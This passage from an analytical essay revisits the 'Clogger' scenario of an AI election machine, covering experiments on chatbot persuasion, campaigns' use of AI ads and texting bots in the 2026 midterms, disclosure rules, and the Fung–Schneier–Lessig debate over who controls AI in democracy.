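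The gaps were wider in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In Canada, they were 8.4 points for the Liberal leader Mark Carney and 9.8 for his Conservative opponent Pierre Poilievre. In the first round of Poland's election, they were 9.5 points for the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for the right-wing Karol Nawrocki. Facts mattered here too, as the pro-Poilievre chatbot lost most of its effect when the researchers told it to avoid them.

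These gaps overstate what one campaign could gain, because they compare people whom two chatbots had pushed in opposite directions. Among people who talked to a chatbot supporting the candidate, Harris gained 2.1 points, Trump 1.4 and Carney 5.0 from before the conversation to after it. These gains are closer to what Clogger would achieve if Dogger did not exist. If both machines reached the same voters, much of the effect might cancel out.

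AI has also become more persuasive relative to humans. In 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos in the same survey. In their 2026 experiments, which used newer models, AI was more persuasive. Chatbots raised support for in-state tuition by about 20 points, while a human advocate's video raised it by 13.5.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, and it beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. Its advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length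 and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since had coaching.

These findings bear on the charge that Clogger would cheat voters of their judgment. People in these experiments responded to arguments and factual claims rather than emotional manipulation, but they could hardly tell which claims were false, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. A voter who changes sides because of a dozen plausible claims, a third of them wrong, has not been given good reasons.

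When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### From a paid survey to an election

Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). An AI that disclosed less might be more persuasive, but there is little evidence for that. Chen, Kalla and colleagues had their chatbot introduce itself to some people as an AI and to others as a human, and it persuaded both groups equally well. This weakens the case for labeling AI, Fung and Lessig's mildest remedy, because a label may inform voters without making them harder to persuade.

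Participants had also agreed to talk, usually for money, and nobody checked how they voted. Getting ordinary voters to talk to a bot is much harder. Chen, Kalla and colleagues bought ads on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with a bot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages.

A real campaign did about as well before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, when a group supporting the liberal candidate used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million voters. Just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The campaign had no comparison group, so the replies cannot show whether the texts changed any votes.

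From their trials, Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video ads. The comparison is biased toward chatbots because the researchers assumed that a chatbot would work as well in a campaign as in their survey, but that an ad would keep only 1 percent of its effect, the lowest figure given by any of the 12 experts they consulted. At the median expert's figure of 14 percent and the same ad prices, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than chatbots. In addition, the estimates count people as persuaded if they changed their minds about a policy, and many of them might still have supported the same candidate.

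How many votes a machine wins depends on how many people talk to it, how far it moves them, and how much of the effect survives until election day. Take a state with five million voters. Suppose that 1 percent of them talk to the machine a month before the election, that it wins over a net 2 percent of those, about what Harris gained in the US experiment, and that a third of the effect lasts:

5,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 1/3 ≈ 333 votes.

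That could decide a very close race, but it is far below Biden's margin of nearly 12,000 votes in Georgia in 2020. If the machine were eight times as persuasive and persuaded 16 percent of the people it talked to, which would be extraordinary for a presidential race, it would still gain only about 2,700 votes. If it were only as persuasive as first assumed but 40 percent of voters talked to it, it would gain about 13,000.

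Doubling any of the three factors doubles the result, but some have more room to grow than others. A campaign can at most triple the lasting effect, by holding the conversations just before the vote, which leaves little time to learn from them. Persuasive power can rise further, though few people change sides in a presidential race. Reach is only 1 percent, so it could in principle grow a hundredfold. A machine that people already chose to talk to every day would therefore have a large advantage over one that had to text them first.

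## What campaigns have built, and the risks that remain

Fung and Lessig expected that once campaign managers believed machines like Clogger worked, competition would push them into using one. By the November 2026 US midterms, AI was routine in campaign offices and common in attack ads. AI that talked to voters was much rarer, and there is no public record of a machine writing, sending, measuring and improving a campaign's messages by itself.

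### Mostly office work

In May 2026 the newsletter Anchor Change surveyed 68 campaign professionals, and 87 percent said they used AI at least several times a week. They used it mainly for research (65 percent), following the news (64 percent) and drafting (59 percent). Only 22 percent used it to target voters, and 18 percent, or about 12 people, used it for chatbots or automated replies. People who volunteer for a survey about AI are probably keener on it than their colleagues, so the share of all campaign professionals using it for chatbots or automated replies may have been lower.

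Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief* (2026) describes a congressional campaign in California's June primary where two engineers built their own software for canvassing and phone banking. The campaign placed 1.5 million calls at roughly a quarter of the usual cost per call, and staff could question its database in plain language through Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Another tool translated a supporter's message into Spanish or Hindi so that they could send it to a friend on WhatsApp. Fung and Lessig had imagined Clogger faking the agreement of a voter's friends, whereas this tool only translated messages from real friends.

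Higher Ground Labs invests in campaign technology for the left, so it has an interest in making that technology sound impressive. But this kind of office work can win votes. Some campaigns used AI to analyze canvassers' conversations and decide whom to persuade, and Working America's experiments had already shown how much a campaign can gain by finding the right voters.

### AI-made advertising

Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The multiple is so large mainly because 2024 spending was tiny, less than about $62,000 based on these figures. Most of the $187 million presumably paid for airtime and placement, which conventionally filmed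 ads also need.

By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI, and spending on them had reached $137 million, Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. That is an average of more than $600,000 per ad, so this was still mass advertising, unlike Clogger's individual messages.

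Several of the best-known ads came from the US Senate race in Texas. Attorney General Ken Paxton attacked Senator John Cornyn, his opponent in the Republican primary, with a clip of Cornyn dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. The clip was obviously fake and carried a small-print notice that AI had made it, according to Deseret News (2026). Cornyn replied with an AI video about Paxton's private life that had no such notice. National Republicans showed another Democrat, James Talarico, reading his own old social media posts aloud, also without a notice. That ad is hard to classify because it used his real posts in a fabricated performance.

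Crockett also used AI. Critics objected to an ad that used it to enlarge the crowd at one of her events, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). Two years earlier, Trump falsely accused Kamala Harris of using AI to enlarge a crowd.

*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of the AI videos had no disclosure. In 2024 many researchers doubted that deceptive fakes mattered much. The 2026 figures do not refute them, because the figures measure spending, not votes. But the fakes of 2024 often came from pranksters, anonymous accounts or a lone consultant like Steve Kramer, whereas by 2026 official campaigns and party committees were openly paying for them.

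### Bots that answer voters

Text-message bots were the closest thing to Clogger. Convos, the company behind the AI assistant in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and wanted more than 100 in 2026. NPR reported that it had about half that many by July, in a year with 435 House races alone. A competitor, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred texts, roughly the same rate as in Wisconsin.

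Spending on these tools was modest. According to Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, candidates had paid about $300,000 partway through the 2026 cycle to Daisychain, which sells AI-powered texting to Democrats, up from about $50,000 in 2024. More than half of the $300,000 came from one Senate campaign. In the 2022 cycle, before ChatGPT was widely used, campaigns spent $4.7 million on an older automated texting service called AmplifAI.

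Some buyers were reluctant. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that he was "personally pretty against AI" but had decided to let chatbots text voters. He wanted people to feel that someone was listening to them. Other campaigns used the same kind of bot to try to change voters' minds.

The bots of 2026 automated only part of Clogger's loop of writing, sending, measuring and adjusting. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a person almost always wrote and sent the first text, and the bot took over if the voter replied. Convos then showed the campaign which questions and complaints came up most often, but people still had to decide how to use that information.

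Developers on the left were working on something closer to Clogger. It uses an AI agent, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. After a canvasser describes a conversation with a voter in a voice memo, the agent transcribes the recording and labels it by issue, according to Anchor Change. It then writes the voter a text that sounds like the candidate and loads it into the campaign's texting software. If a campaign let the agent send the text and learn from the reply, it would have most of Clogger's loop but still lack a reliable measure of votes.

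A more advanced system might exist in secret. Vector's Marty Santalucia told NPR that clients dislike publicity, partly because they want to protect their "secret sauce." In *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025), Schneier and Nathan Sanders recall that Trump's 2016 campaign publicly scorned data while relying heavily on digital advertising and on Cambridge Analytica, a firm that exploited voters' social media data. They expect that some of the most important uses of AI in 2026 may also become public only later. But a fully automated campaign would be hard to hide completely, because millions of phones would have its messages and campaign finance reports would probably list payments for it.

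### How much of a race it has been

There is some evidence of an arms race. In May 2024, *After being outmaneuvered by Trump on social media in 2016* (Subramanian, 2024) described Democrats as being in a "fevered race" with Republicans to exploit AI. In Anchor Change's survey, 74 percent of campaign professionals thought AI would be essential to staying competitive within one or two election cycles. Higher Ground Labs tells Democrats that while they get used to AI's existence, their opponents are learning how to win with it. Fung and Lessig expected consultants to reason this way.

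But Republicans were about 20 percentage points ahead of Democrats in adopting AI, according to figures from a consultants' association that Higher Ground Labs cites, and the gap persisted as use grew in both parties. Many Democrats worry about what AI does to jobs and the environment. Some also saw an electoral advantage in restraint, as the title of Semafor's *As Republicans embrace AI in campaigning, Democrats bet on a backlash* suggests. If voters punish campaigns for using AI, competition could slow its spread.

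Companies that sell conventional texting had their own reasons to avoid bots. Nathan Rifkin, who co-runs the progressive firm Scale to Win, told NPR that a bot might give false information or say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, adds that it might make promises the campaign does not endorse. These worries are mostly about losing votes, so they fit Fung and Lessig's claim. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, said that using generative AI to communicate with voters was unethical. His objection is closer to the restraint Fung and Lessig thought would fail, although he also competes with the companies selling bots.

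The makers of Ashley, an AI phone caller that could hold a conversation, gave it a robotic voice and had it disclose that it was artificial. Most people interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *Forget Deepfakes* doubted that such voluntary limits would last once a deceptive AI system had clearly succeeded.

No campaign has published such a success, deceptive or otherwise. After the midterms, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remained open. Campaigns competed hard to use AI that saves money, where the benefit is obvious. They had much less reason to compete to use AI that persuades, so its slow spread is only weak evidence against the arms-race claim.

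In *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025), Schneier and Sanders predicted that one side would account for most of the adoption of AI and might gain a systematic advantage, an outcome Fung and Lessig had not discussed. An election with Clogger but no Dogger would be less fair than one with both, because the two machines would partly cancel each other out.

### What became of the remedies

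The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, kept the high-risk category that Fung and Lessig had pointed to. The obligations for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, and the Parliament and the member states both backed December 2, 2027, as the new date. On that timetable, a campaign in France's April 2027 presidential election could use Clogger without meeting the high-risk requirements.

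The United States had no federal disclosure rule for AI in campaign ads. By May 2026, 29 states had either banned political deepfakes or required campaigns to disclose them, according to Deseret News. Representative Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, proposed letting candidates sue over "materially deceptive" AI ads. These measures address fake media, so a bot that sent accurate messages in its own name would not violate them, even if it learned to exploit voters' weaknesses.

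Rules for the bots themselves were rarer. NPR found that campaigns in North Dakota and California had to disclose in the first message if people were talking to a virtual assistant, and that New Jersey might adopt its own rule. Requiring disclosure in the first message doesn't fit well with the industry's methods, because a person usually sends the first text and the bot joins later.

Most campaigns did not make up for this voluntarily. The newsletter Anchor Change reported that only 12 percent of professionals who used AI for material that voters would see always disclosed it. In a separate poll, 78 percent of likely voters called disclosure at least somewhat important. Anchor Change also argues that a bare "AI was used" label is nearly useless, since it could refer to an invented video or a shortened email. None of these American rules requires a fuller label like Fung and Lessig's sample.

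The experiments on personalization gave little support to Fung and Lessig's proposal to restrict personal data, but there is another argument for it. In *The use of AI by election campaigns*, the political scientist Florian Foos (2024) argues that AI can talk to voters at scale only where campaigns can get contact details such as phone numbers, which depends on each country's data rules. Restricting that data could therefore limit how many voters a campaign's bot reaches, however persuasive it is.

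### Voters who go to the AI themselves

Limits on phone numbers would not affect a voter who asks a chatbot about the candidates. In polling that Higher Ground Labs presented after the California primary, 15 percent of voters said they planned to do this. Another 62 percent planned to use Google, which puts AI summaries above its search results. One voter, facing 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and called the result the most informed voting he had ever done.

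The 15 percent only stated a plan and may not have had a conversation, but that is far more than the roughly 1 percent who answered the texts in Wisconsin. The important difference is that a general chatbot is supposed to help its user, while Clogger would serve its client. A general chatbot can still mislead people. In 2024, Matt Lusty, a Utah consultant, asked ChatGPT whom a "MAGA Republican" should vote for, and it recommended a candidate because of a Trump endorsement that did not exist.

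Campaigns have begun trying to influence these answers. Run for Something, a progressive group, built a tool that checks daily what chatbots tell people about a candidate and suggests how to change it. The main method is to put detailed information on sites the models draw from, such as local news sites and the election website Ballotpedia. This can correct mistakes, but it can also slant the answers. Voters may take those answers for neutral advice, which they are less likely to do with a text from a candidate.

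The company that runs a chatbot can influence voters more directly, because it can change the instructions that shape every answer and doesn't need to buy ads or collect phone numbers to reach people. None of this evidence shows a company changing those instructions to help a candidate.

### Who controls the machines

Fung does not appear to have mentioned Clogger by name since the 2023 essay, but he has written a chapter with Bailey Flanigan and the political scientists Foos and Charles Stewart on AI in campaigns, election administration, social movements and public deliberation (Flanigan, Foos and colleagues, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*). They conclude that AI has shown persuasive abilities beyond those of traditional methods. The newer survey experiments support this, but no one has yet shown it in a real campaign.

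They also warn that AI could concentrate control in platforms and well-funded groups, even as it helps more people take part in politics. They argue that its effect on democracy depends on competition, regulation, political leadership and how organizations use it, not only on its capabilities. This view leaves more room for choice than the 2023 essay did, but because there are four authors, it is impossible to tell how far Fung himself changed his mind.

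In July 2026 Fung discussed AI with Schneier in the Ash Center's *An Optimistic Take on AI and Democracy*. He said that what kind of AI society builds is "maybe the biggest democratic decision". Leading American companies want superintelligence, he said, and the public has little say in that goal. He would prefer technology that, like a bicycle, helps individuals do what they already want to do. Fung's concern had moved from the goal of one campaign machine to who sets the goals of far more powerful systems.

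Schneier replied that this was a problem of money in politics, not AI. He thinks familiar reforms such as ranked-choice voting would help democracy withstand AI, and he wants publicly funded models, like Switzerland's Apertus, as an alternative to corporate ones. Fung disagreed with the diagnosis and called it partly a failure of imagination, because people assume AI can take only one form.

Schneier is also more hopeful about AI in campaigns. He said it "enhances your power," whatever you want to do with it, and a city council candidate with no staff has the most to gain. He pointed to Takahiro Anno, the Tokyo candidate whose avatar answered voters' questions in 2024. Anno has since won a seat in Japan's upper house, and his party pays engineers to build software that interviews citizens and turns their answers into policy proposals. The software relies on the same ability to converse that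 makes Clogger threatening, but the party uses it to find out what voters want.

Sanders has suggested that campaign chatbots could inform voters in local races, but Winters, of the privacy group EPIC, told Tech Policy Press that he did not see them as "a positive use case." The evidence on who benefits is mixed. Parsi was a long-shot candidate, and two engineers were enough to equip a congressional campaign, which supports Schneier's view. But a small campaign with a good chatbot still has to get voters' attention, and richer opponents can spend more on that.

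Schneier expects capable models to run on ordinary laptops and phones, which would weaken the big companies' hold on AI but also make rules hard to enforce, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Fung, who runs such models on his own laptop, agreed that this would make dangerous uses very difficult to regulate. A ban on Clogger that relied on a few AI companies to refuse political work would then fail. Rules for campaigns, texting firms and phone networks would have a better chance, because anyone who wants to contact millions of voters still has to go through them.

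Lessig would shield some decisions from AI entirely. He sees harm in an older kind of AI, the systems that choose what people see on social media to keep them using it. In *Protected Democracy*, Lessig (2025) proposes "protected democratic deliberation", similar to citizen assemblies. In these assemblies, ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and discuss an issue before making recommendations. Members serve only briefly, so a campaign has little time to study them, and organizers can make sure they all hear both sides.

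Such an assembly protects only its members, and only partly, because they still use their phones at home and somebody has to choose the experts who brief them. If their recommendations go to a legislature or a referendum, Clogger can target the people who vote on them. Giving assemblies binding power would prevent that, but a few hundred unelected people could then overrule everyone else, which many voters would not accept as democratic either.
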